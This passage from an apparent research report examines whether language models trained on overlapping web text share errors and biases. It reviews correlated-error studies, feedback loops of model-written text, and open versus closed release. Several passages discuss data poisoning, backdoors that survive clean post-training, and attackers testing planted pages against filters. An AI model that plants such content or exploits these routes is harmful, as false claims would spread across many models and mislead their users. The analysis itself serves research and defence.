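Models now write some of the web text that later models learn from, so an error can re-enter the training data. The microscopy phrase may have already passed from an old scan to a model, then into new papers and back onto the web. In newer cases, the models produce the original error. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that supposed researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are turning up in the academic record. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlights a large study of citations to papers that don't exist. Once a journal or repository has published an invented name or reference, it looks like any other to a crawler.

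A simple model helps to show when this makes an error worse. Suppose that human writers make a certain mistake in a share h of the passages on some subject. Models write a fraction a of the passages in the next corpus, and they make the mistake g times as often as it appeared in their own training data. If eₙ is the share of passages with the mistake in one corpus, the share in the next is

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)h + a g eₙ

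As long as ag is below 1, this settles at

e = (1 − a)h / (1 − ag)

If g = 1, models repeat the mistake as often as it appears in their training data, and the share stays at h however much they write. If they write 30% of the text and make the mistake twice as often as it appears in their training data (a = 0.3, g = 2), the share settles at 1.75 times h. If every human writer then stopped making the mistake, 60% of that share would remain after one round of training and about a fifth after three.

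These values are only illustrative, but there is reason to expect g to differ between subjects, because a model that gives its most likely answer tends to repeat whichever version is most common in its data. The most common version is usually correct on a well-covered subject, so model-written text should make rare mistakes rarer. On an obscure subject, the mistake may be the most common version, as it apparently was for the sentences from the 1950s papers, and models will then repeat it nearly every time. Real corpora also change more slowly than the formula implies, because developers keep using old snapshots.

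Text written with AI models can carry errors between companies that share no filters. Anthropic could remove every copy of a false claim from its corpus and still take it in later from pages that people wrote with GPT. Filters may even favor such pages. DCLM's classifier, for example, was trained partly on GPT-4's answers, so it probably scores text in a similar style highly.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that this will cause more problems as datasets take in more text from language models. It is hard to say how fast that is happening, because any estimate depends on detection software, which labels some human writing as machine-written and misses some machine writing.

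### Bias in the corpus and bias in the record

A developer who stopped using Common Crawl would escape only some of these problems. The cut-off ends of long pages, the .com-heavy snapshots of 2013 to 2015 and the English pages that multilingual sites serve to an American crawler would go away with a different source. Other biases are present throughout the written record. If few people publish in Amharic online, every crawler will find little Amharic. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that 79% of the named people in their samples were men, before any filtering. Part of that comes from Wikidata, which lists more men than women, but Wikidata's imbalance reflects whom people have written about. Google's private crawlers would collect much the same record.

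For most skews, nobody knows how much comes from the web itself and how much from the crawl, because nobody has a reliable picture of the whole web to compare the crawl with. English is the clearest example. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only 20% of web pages are. The difference between counting sites and counting pages explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Baack describes most of Common Crawl's text as English. That is roughly in line with the web by W3Techs' figure, in which case changing the source would do little, but more than twice as much English as there should be by OBDILCI's.

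The small share of Chinese text looks more like a bias of the corpus. OBDILCI estimates that Chinese makes up 19% of all web pages but only 2.8% of those on the million most visited sites, and attributes the gap partly to rankings that favour European languages. Common Crawl chooses sites by their links, which may favour those languages too. China's .cn is not among the 16 most common domain endings in its archive, although many Chinese sites use .com. A developer with a good crawler inside China could therefore have a very different corpus from one that relies on Common Crawl.

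Post-training could also contribute to shared biases. Cohere (2026), a company that develops language models, tagged training data for signs of particular cultures and found many more in pretraining data than in any post-training dataset. A model could therefore learn about a culture from the web but get almost no practice using that knowledge. This makes it hard to identify the cause of a shared bias from a model's answers alone. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found that all the models they tested produced harmful stereotypes, many of them the same ones, and that these were usually specific to a language or common to a cultural region. If the models had absorbed what people in each region write, one would expect this regional pattern, and a different crawl would not remove it. But similar post-training could also leave the same stereotypes in place, and separating the two explanations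 would require models that differ only in their pretraining data.

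## Do models trained on overlapping data make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance predicts, and this tendency is stronger in more accurate models. In experiments with small models, overlapping training data makes models more alike. But nobody has run such an experiment at the scale of current commercial models, and several other causes could also produce these shared errors.

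### Counting shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of shared failure, because accurate models often agree by both being right. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), two unrelated models agree on at least 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, and on at least 25% if each is right half the time. A better measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong.

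Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on about 40 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). Each question has three wrong options, so if the models pick among them at random, they will pick the same one about 13 times, or one-third of the time. If they actually pick the same one 24 times, the agreement rate is

24 ÷ 40 = 0.60

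Someone who trusts the two models whenever they agree would then accept 24 false answers instead of 13.

This rate does not measure how often both models are wrong at once, which the beta-factor formula predicts. If both models were wrong at once more often, say on 100 questions, the same rate of 0.60 would produce 60 false answers.

### Exams and résumés

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public leaderboards covering more than 350 models. One is Stanford's HELM, which uses the four-option general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The other is run by Hugging Face and has mostly ten-option questions, so models agree by chance much less often.

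| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |
| Change if one company made both | +0.022 | +0.066 |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | not measured | +0.076 |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.135 | +0.050 |

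The last three rows come from a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The accuracy row is the sum of three coefficients. On HELM, accuracy has about six times the effect of having the same developer. A buyer who replaces two mediocre models with the best models from two rival companies will therefore get fewer errors, but the new models' remaining errors will match more often.

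Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Shared web text is very unlikely to produce such a close match, and an undisclosed common origin would explain it better.

The team also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The team then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had ranked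 applicants at random. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so even good human recruiters would have rejected many of the same people.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

The chance baseline assumes that a model picks among the wrong options at random. But many exam questions have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, and two models with nothing in common could both choose it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards to allow for this. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. The probability that model j judges item i correctly is

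P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, aᵢ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option is a hard item. Whatever correlation is left after this formula has made its predictions counts as excess.

Most of the excess correlation disappeared on HELM, and for some pairs it became slightly negative, but some remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Models on that leaderboard fell into groups that matched their developers and families better than the subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that it contains some monoculture.

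The HELM result doesn't mean that the models are independent. When the researchers fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among them fell to the level of noise, even though one company made them all. It returned as they added models from other developers. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the formula can't distinguish that from a hard question. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

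This ambiguity is a particular problem for shared web text. If every developer's corpus contained the same false answer, every model might get the question wrong, and the formula would count the question as hard. This baseline could therefore hide the kind of failure that a common source would cause, while Kim and colleagues' baseline probably overstates shared failure.

Errors in the answer key could also make models look alike. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and two models answer independently. If each model gives the true answer 95% of the time, both will usually do so on the 20 faulty questions, and the leaderboard will record a shared error each time. Among questions where both models are marked wrong, they would give the same answer about 87% of the time. For two models that give the true answer 60% of the time, the figure would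 be about 35%, barely above chance, because real errors outnumber the faulty questions. A few bad questions could therefore make accurate models seem to err alike. This calculation is only an illustration, but the same effect would contribute to the link between accuracy and agreement on any benchmark with a flawed key.

The multiple-choice format can also make models appear to share gaps in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that tended to be answered correctly or incorrectly together across 24 models, which might indicate such a gap. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It also depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a marginal excess remained without it.

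### Forecasts, labels and compressed text

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The error on each question is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training barely changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, and cites earlier research that puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

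These correlations are less striking than they look, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose 40% of the events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to each other and to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes then have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, and the errors have a correlation of

0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.79

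Two forecasters with nothing in common could therefore have a correlation about as high as that between GPT-4o and Claude. A fair comparison would need the correlation between individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors varied across topics in much the same way as the models' errors, which is consistent with the models having learned their biases from human writing. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in questions resolved after the release.

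*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares the documents that different language models mislabel. In one dataset, both models in a pair mislabelled an average of 52% of the documents that at least one of them mislabelled. That share would be only 11% for two models that each mislabelled a fifth of the documents independently. The models' errors overlapped less with those of RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, and the paper attributes the difference to the newer models' similar training data and procedures. It also considers whether the codebook, the written instructions for labelling, caused the shared errors.

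#### Generative-process diversity

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write differently also fail differently. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with compression software, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two texts, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both joined together, the distance between them is

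(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 220 bytes together share no patterns, and their distance is 1. If they compress to 160 bytes together, the distance is 0.5. The researchers also scrambled the byte order of each answer and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the scrambled text. They call what remains generative-process diversity.

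They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question, and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They calculated each pair's baseline from the other 36 models, so it allowed for tempting wrong options. Like Jo and colleagues' formula, it also treated as expected a mistake that nearly every model made.

Excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different ones, where 0 means no more than the baseline. It barely changed with differences in the meaning of the models' answers alone, which were measured separately (0.141 and 0.139). With ability and meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation between diversity and shared failure was −0.216. The relationship was negative on all ten benchmarks, so it is probably real, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The compression distance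 can also reflect post-training, prompts or sampling settings, so it doesn't show whether the training data made two models alike.

### Experiments that vary the data

None of these studies compared models that share training data with models that don't. Kim and colleagues' regression doesn't measure data overlap, and most developers don't publish enough information for anyone to calculate it. If nearly every model on a leaderboard was trained on Common Crawl, there is also no comparison group.

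Some researchers infer by elimination that shared web text causes models to make the same mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four model families misjudged the features of writing systems in similar ways. It attributes this to web text because the models differ in "essentially every respect except one". But competing companies also use similar architectures and post-training, and a historical bias in the written record would affect any corpus.

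Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), they measure this with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1%. If all three actually fail 0.5%, H is 5.

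The team trained simple models on credit and census records. In one arrangement, all the models learned from the same records, and in the other, each had separate records from the same source. The models that shared records usually had a higher H, although the two groups had nearly the same accuracy. The gap in H closed as the training sets grew, since large samples from one source contain much the same information. If this holds for language models, two companies' models could make similar errors even if their corpora had few pages in common, because both corpora came from the web.

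Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects in experiments by Bommasani and colleagues. They expected image classifiers built on the same pretrained model to make more similar mistakes than classifiers trained from scratch, but found the reverse. In their language experiments, the classifiers that changed the shared model least made the most similar mistakes, as expected.

#### Overlap between pairs of models

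In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues at Duke University (2025) trained pairs of models on datasets of equal size and varied the share of examples the datasets had in common from none to all. The models were image classifiers, an image generator and small text generators trained on Shakespeare or simple children's stories. For text, they split the corpus into 80 blocks and distributed them between the two models. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds for images and six for text.

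The researchers compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes from an input before producing an answer. For each model, they made a table of how similarly it represented every pair of test inputs, then scored how closely two models' tables matched. Scores rose steadily with training data overlap for nearly every kind of model, including on test data unlike anything in training. The image generator was a partial exception.

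The researchers also varied what the models learned to do. Some pairs of models learned from the same pictures but with different labels, so one model might identify shapes and the other digits. Pairs with more similar tasks had more similar representations. To compare the effects of data and task overlap, the researchers calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing the degree of overlap helps predict the similarity of the models. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together.

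These results support the idea that shared data makes models more alike internally, though a shared task may have a larger effect. That ranking is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of experiments, and the task figure comes from a single type of image classifier. All the models were small, and each pair had the same architecture. The experiments measured internal similarity, not shared mistakes, and two models can represent an input similarly but still give different answers. Language models from competing companies all learn to predict text and then to act as assistants, so this evidence suggests they would be fairly similar even if they were trained on separate data.

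Data alone doesn't determine which mistakes a model makes. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, researchers at the insurer Munich Re and one of its subsidiaries, trained several types of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures. Two networks of the same type made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other types. When the team fine-tuned several companies' language models on the same financial news, errors were more widely correlated. The researchers attribute this to the transformer architecture that all the language models use.

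### Same data, different seeds

Two models can also have identical data and architecture and differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten such models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. Accuracy was nearly the same across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs.

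Their answers differed much more. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On four-option questions, that means two models trained on exactly the same data choose the same option roughly 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But small models often guess, and their guesses vary with the seed.

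*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-token predictions from language models trained under different random seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, moved apart as the models learned to use context, and then grew more alike again. This last change was faster in larger models and never really happened in the smallest. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". Their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start.

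Most names and technical terms are rare words, and an obscure false claim would depend on them. In models this small, chance determines much of what a model learns about rare words, so one bad page may affect some models and not others. Larger models may be more consistent. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both completed the old microscopy papers with the same nonsense phrase. If the trend with size continues, shared data will determine more of a model's behaviour as models grow. That would be bad for anyone who relies on several models, but the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters.

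### Other explanations

Li, Vu and colleagues describe the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations of the world become more alike as the models grow and perform more tasks. This would help explain why accurate models resemble each other even if they learned from different text. It explains shared correct answers more easily than shared mistakes, because there is only one reality to represent but many ways to get it wrong. As models improve, though, their remaining mistakes may be on the most misleading questions, which would lead different models to the same wrong answers.

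Language models also learn about the world only indirectly, through text. A perfect text predictor would reproduce common misconceptions in the contexts where people write them. Two models could therefore converge on the same false claim because both had become better at predicting web text. In that case, attributing the shared error to convergence would be the same as attributing it to shared data.

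Companies post-train their models in similar ways, and similar preferences among human raters could push models toward the same answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

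The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the example answers. The team found the same with two other models that outside developers had fine-tuned on the same pair of datasets. This weakens the post-training explanation, but it doesn't show that the pretraining data is responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. OLMo and T5 both learned largely from Common Crawl text, yet the versions their developers fine-tuned had opposite biases on two of three tests, so training on the same archive evidently doesn't determine this kind of behaviour.

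Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion about creative writing. They asked three pretrained models from different developers to write metaphors, using a prompt that imitated the start of an assistant's reply. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama 3.1 usually compared time to a river, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 usually compared it to a thief. The most common metaphor for nostalgia differed across all three.

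The researchers also added one example of an odd metaphor, comparing time to a sandwich, to Llama's fine-tuning data, but the model kept writing about rivers. It learned an odd metaphor only when the data included five to seven copies. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a model's existing preferences more easily than it creates new ones. But Fortier and colleagues didn't study the pretraining corpora in detail, and they found in a preliminary check that how often a metaphor appears there doesn't by itself predict which one a model will prefer.

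**Learning from other models.** A model can copy mistakes from text that other companies' models wrote. In subliminal learning, it also picks up traits that the text doesn't mention, such as a preference for dogs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models of about a billion parameters, this effect was much stronger when the model learning from the text was a copy of the one that wrote it. The effect was far weaker, but usually still present, between models with different initial weights or different corpora. Competing companies' models presumably don't start from the same weights, so they probably pass few hidden traits to each other.

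### Separating the causes

To isolate the effect of shared data, researchers would have to train one architecture on different corpora, give every model the same post-training and count the shared errors. *DataDecide* (2025) released models that could be used for a small-scale version of this test. It trained on 25 mixtures of data, in 14 configurations with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. Comparing the errors shared by models that differ only in seed with those shared by models that differ only in corpus would show how much of the agreement depends on the data. But several of the corpora, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu, are filtered from Common Crawl, so the comparison would measure the effect of sharing filters more than the effect of sharing a source.

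The equivalent experiment with a flagship model would require a second, equally large corpus from different sources. Itzhak and colleagues called pretraining even a single 7-billion-parameter model on different corpora "costly and unrealistic", so they swapped fine-tuning data instead. Although the agreement between current models is well documented, nobody yet knows how much of it would remain if the models had been trained on different text.

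Benchmark results also can't rule out a shared backdoor, because two models could make unrelated errors on ordinary inputs and still respond to the same trigger.

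## Does open or closed release avoid the shared dependence?

Neither open nor closed release avoids the shared dependence. Publishing a model's weights lets many organisations adapt it, and competition between closed developers lets buyers spread their risk over several companies. Both can stop one company's mistake from reaching everyone, but neither changes the web text that the models learned from. Open and closed models differ more in how easily people can attack, inspect and repair them than in their dependence on that text.

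### The argument for open weights

The usual argument for open release is that people can change an open-weight model. A closed model's developer alone decides how it behaves, and every application that uses it inherits that decision. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, write that open-weight models are easier to customise and so "may yield more diverse downstream model behavior", which would make shared failures less severe. They compare relying on one model to relying on a few chip designs. The Meltdown and Spectre security flaws put a huge number of computers at risk at once because so many had Intel or ARM-based processors.

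The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, gave a second reason in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It expected open weights to increase the number of models that businesses can build on, so that fewer businesses have to rely on the leading firms. It also raised the main objection, that an open-weight model could create its own monoculture if enough people adopted it. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues had seen early signs of monoculture in both kinds of model. The open-weight model BERT had 24 million downloads in a month, and hundreds of applications ran on GPT-3, which is closed.

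Customising a model does little to reduce its dependence on shared training data. Kapoor and colleagues list three techniques: quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision; pruning, which deletes some of them; and fine-tuning. Only fine-tuning adds text, and far less than pretraining used. A model that a hospital fine-tunes on its own notes keeps nearly everything it learned from the web, including errors the notes don't address. In the poisoning experiments, clean post-training removed most of a planted opinion but left some backdoors almost intact.

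Cost also limits how far open weights can reduce the shared dependence. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing needed to train the Llama 2 models at 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and NTIA expected the cost gap between customising a model and pretraining one to widen. If that is right, the number of adapted versions will grow much faster than the number of separately pretrained models, and only separate pretraining can replace the web text a model learned from.

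Customers can also customise closed models by giving them different instructions, tools and documents. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing AI agents by their complete configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, rather than by model alone. Firms that configure the same closed model differently might therefore behave less alike than "monoculture" implies, at least on tasks where the configuration matters more than what the model learned in pretraining.

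The second reason is stronger. A developer who pretrains a new open-weight model chooses its filters and post-training, so buyers get a real alternative even if the developer started with the same snapshots as everyone else. But a new closed model from a new company would also give them one. The benefit comes from the separate pretraining, and releasing the weights matters mainly because it makes the model cheap to adopt.

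Meltdown and Spectre are an awkward example for the customisation argument. Intel and ARM are different companies with different designs, but the flaws affected both because their chips used similar techniques to run faster. This is closer to a common-mode vulnerability than to a monoculture, and a buyer with both kinds of computer would still have been vulnerable.

### The argument for competing closed models

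People more often assume than argue that competition between closed developers provides enough diversity. Kim and colleagues open their study by describing the assumption that different data, architectures and providers make models less alike. The assumption is plausible because closed developers run their own crawlers, buy licensed text, write private filters and have records of what their users ask. They keep these things secret from one another, so their corpora ought to differ more than those of two developers who both downloaded FineWeb.

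A version of the assumption appears in financial regulation. The FSB (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned about banks' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers and asked how easily a bank could replace one. A second supplier addresses that concern by protecting the bank if the first one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has an outage. But regulators know that suppliers are only part of the problem. In slides on AI and financial stability, Oezcan (2025) listed "Cloud & Model Concentration", which makes firms dependent on third parties, separately from "Common Models & Data", which can make markets move together.

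Engineers have tested the same assumption in other fields. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program so that they won't all make the same mistake. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written versions can still fail together. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. It also describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The plant had both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which protects against a fault in either kind of drive, but the packing failed on both kinds. Such events are rare, and the handbook lists none of this type that affected different kinds of pump between 2006 and 2020. Two closed models from rival companies might be like those pumps, with different owners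 and training methods but some of the same training data.

#### How much does switching models help?

Using different models makes joint failures less common. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms had used one model that ranked people the same way each time, 75% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each chose at random from 20 models, about 20% would have got none. The models came from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and included both open-weight and closed models.

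Results for computer code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by one model tend to fail on the same inputs, and that failures overlap less between programs written by different models. The least similar pair was GPT-OSS (open-weight) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed), with a score of 0.80. The most similar pair of weak models was Claude 3 Haiku (closed) and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (open-weight), with a score of 2.40. Both pairs combined an open-weight model with a closed one, so that combination evidently doesn't determine how similar two models' failures are.

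In that study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, but on the multiple-choice leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways.

Neither kind of release avoids shared mistakes in the benchmark results. Kim and colleagues found them on both leaderboards they studied, one covering models with public weights and the other including many proprietary ones. The averages can't show which kind of model is more alike, because the two leaderboards use different questions and different numbers of answer options.

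Similar errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one supplier's model check the work of another's. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. Using a judge from a different company should therefore reduce the problem, but it doesn't make the verdict independent.

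### What release changes in the beta-factor model

The beta-factor model makes it possible to separate what a choice of release can change from what it can't. Split β, the shared fraction of each model's failures, into two parts. Let m be the share of failures that the models have in common because they descend from the same weights, and w the share that they have in common because their developers used the same web text. For k models, the chance that all of them fail on a question is then

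P(all k fail) ≈ (m + w)p + ((1 − m − w)p)ᵏ

Suppose p = 0.01, w = 0.1, and fine-tuned versions of the same model share another half of their failures (m = 0.5). These values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

| Arrangement | m | w | Chance that every model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | – | – | 1 in 100 |
| Five fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 in 1,000 |
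| Five separately pretrained models, shared web text | 0 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five separately pretrained models, no shared text | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |

Open weights can raise k, because more people can afford to make their own version. Using models with different origins, open or closed, lowers m. Neither changes w, which depends on where the developers got their text.

The formula also shows why shared web text is a poor argument for either side. If w is the same for open and closed models, and k is large enough to ignore the last term, the difference between the two is

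P(open) − P(closed) ≈ (m for open − m for closed) × p

and w has dropped out. NTIA reasoned about risk in the same way. It counted a risk as a "marginal" risk of open weights only if it was greater than the corresponding risk from closed models, while warning that the government should manage both. Someone who objects to open-weight models because they learned from poisoned web pages has to explain why closed models didn't, and an advocate of open weights who makes the same complaint about closed models has the same problem.

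The term w reduces the benefit that either side can claim. Compared with one model for everybody, diversity lowers the chance of a joint failure by (1 − m − w)p. With five separately pretrained models, that reduction is 0.010 without shared text and 0.009 with it. Neither adding models nor majority voting can recover the lost 0.001. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* gives the same common-cause term for a safety system that needs one working sensor out of two as for one that needs two out of three.

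Closed and open developers may have somewhat different values of w. A closed developer with a lot of licensed text might depend less on the web, but no closed developer publishes its training mix, and some developers of open-weight models also buy text. Halving the web's share of a corpus also wouldn't necessarily halve w. In the experiments with simple backdoors, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, so adding private text wouldn't have weakened it.

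Engineering checklists also give only limited credit for buying different equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen describe one from 1987 that estimates β by scoring eight features of a system, including how physically separate the units are, how similar they are and how well staff are trained. The worst score on every feature gives β = 0.30, and changing only similarity from worst to best lowers that by about 0.035. Experts chose these weights for industrial equipment, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. But the checklist shows how using a different supplier can change one coupling factor and may leave the others unchanged.

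### Attack, audit and repair

Most of the disagreement about attackers and auditors is about whether developers publish their data and filters, which they can withhold even when they release a model's weights.

#### Who can study the pipeline?

The argument for keeping filters secret is that attackers could otherwise test text against them before posting it. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can do this but doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's systems. Such testing helped little with planted comments, but an attacker who owns a website controls the whole page that the filters evaluate. Published filters are therefore probably more useful to someone running a network of fake news sites than to someone posting comments.

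Attackers can practise on open models, which weakens the protection that secrecy gives closed ones. NTIA warned that experiments on open weights could reveal ways to exploit proprietary models, since open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. Training on the same web text may be one of those properties. Someone who had planted a false claim online could measure the exact probability an open-weight model gives it, then use the result to estimate roughly whether the claim had also reached closed models. This would be only a guess, because private filters and post-training could have removed the claim.

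Defenders can run the same tests, and a researcher who finds a planted page can tell every developer at once, but a closed developer that finds one in its own corpus has no obligation to tell its rivals.

#### Who can check the data?

The argument for openness is strongest here, but it applies mainly to open-data models. Kapoor and colleagues say that researchers need the training data to work out how a bias in the text becomes a bias in the model, or whether a model has already learned the answers to a benchmark. Releasing the weights alone doesn't provide that data. In 2024 they cited evidence that developers of major open models were more transparent than developers of closed ones. The European disclosures of 2026 don't show such a clear pattern for Common Crawl.

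Open weights are still useful to an auditor. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat, and their safety measures can block some kinds of test. An auditor who has downloaded a model can run the same questions on it years later, without a filter blocking them.

Audits of open data also help users of closed models. A poisoned page found in FineWeb came from a public Common Crawl snapshot, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both named Common Crawl as a source. The discovery doesn't prove that either company's model learned from the page, but it gives the companies and their customers something specific to test for. Closed developers therefore benefit from open data without having to release their own.

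#### Who can replace a faulty model?

A closed developer can withdraw or replace a model for every customer, and can block particular requests while it works on a better fix. It may also notice the problem first, because it can see how people use the model. An open-weight developer cannot withdraw or change copies that people already have, or block requests to them. NTIA illustrated how completely a developer can give up control with Mistral's release of Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists this lack of central control over modified and redistributed copies among the risks of openness.

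Two things make the difference smaller in practice. First, many people use open-weight models through a hosting service such as Amazon Bedrock. Kapoor and colleagues note that hosts know which models their customers use, so a developer could work with them to replace a faulty one. Second, withdrawing a model is much easier than fixing it. Graf and colleagues say that removing a fault that comes from pretraining data may require training the model again from scratch, which takes a closed developer as long as anyone else.

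Central control also spreads bad updates as quickly as good ones, and customers who disagree with a change can't keep the old version. Users of open weights can stay with a version that works, fix a problem themselves or switch to a different base without asking permission. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar case against restricting the spread of AI. It calls such attempts "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint, and it prefers defences spread across society. This argument is persuasive for organisations with the staff to notice a fault and act on it. For a small clinic with a model that a contractor installed two years ago, automatic replacement is probably safer.

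#### Private data and post-training

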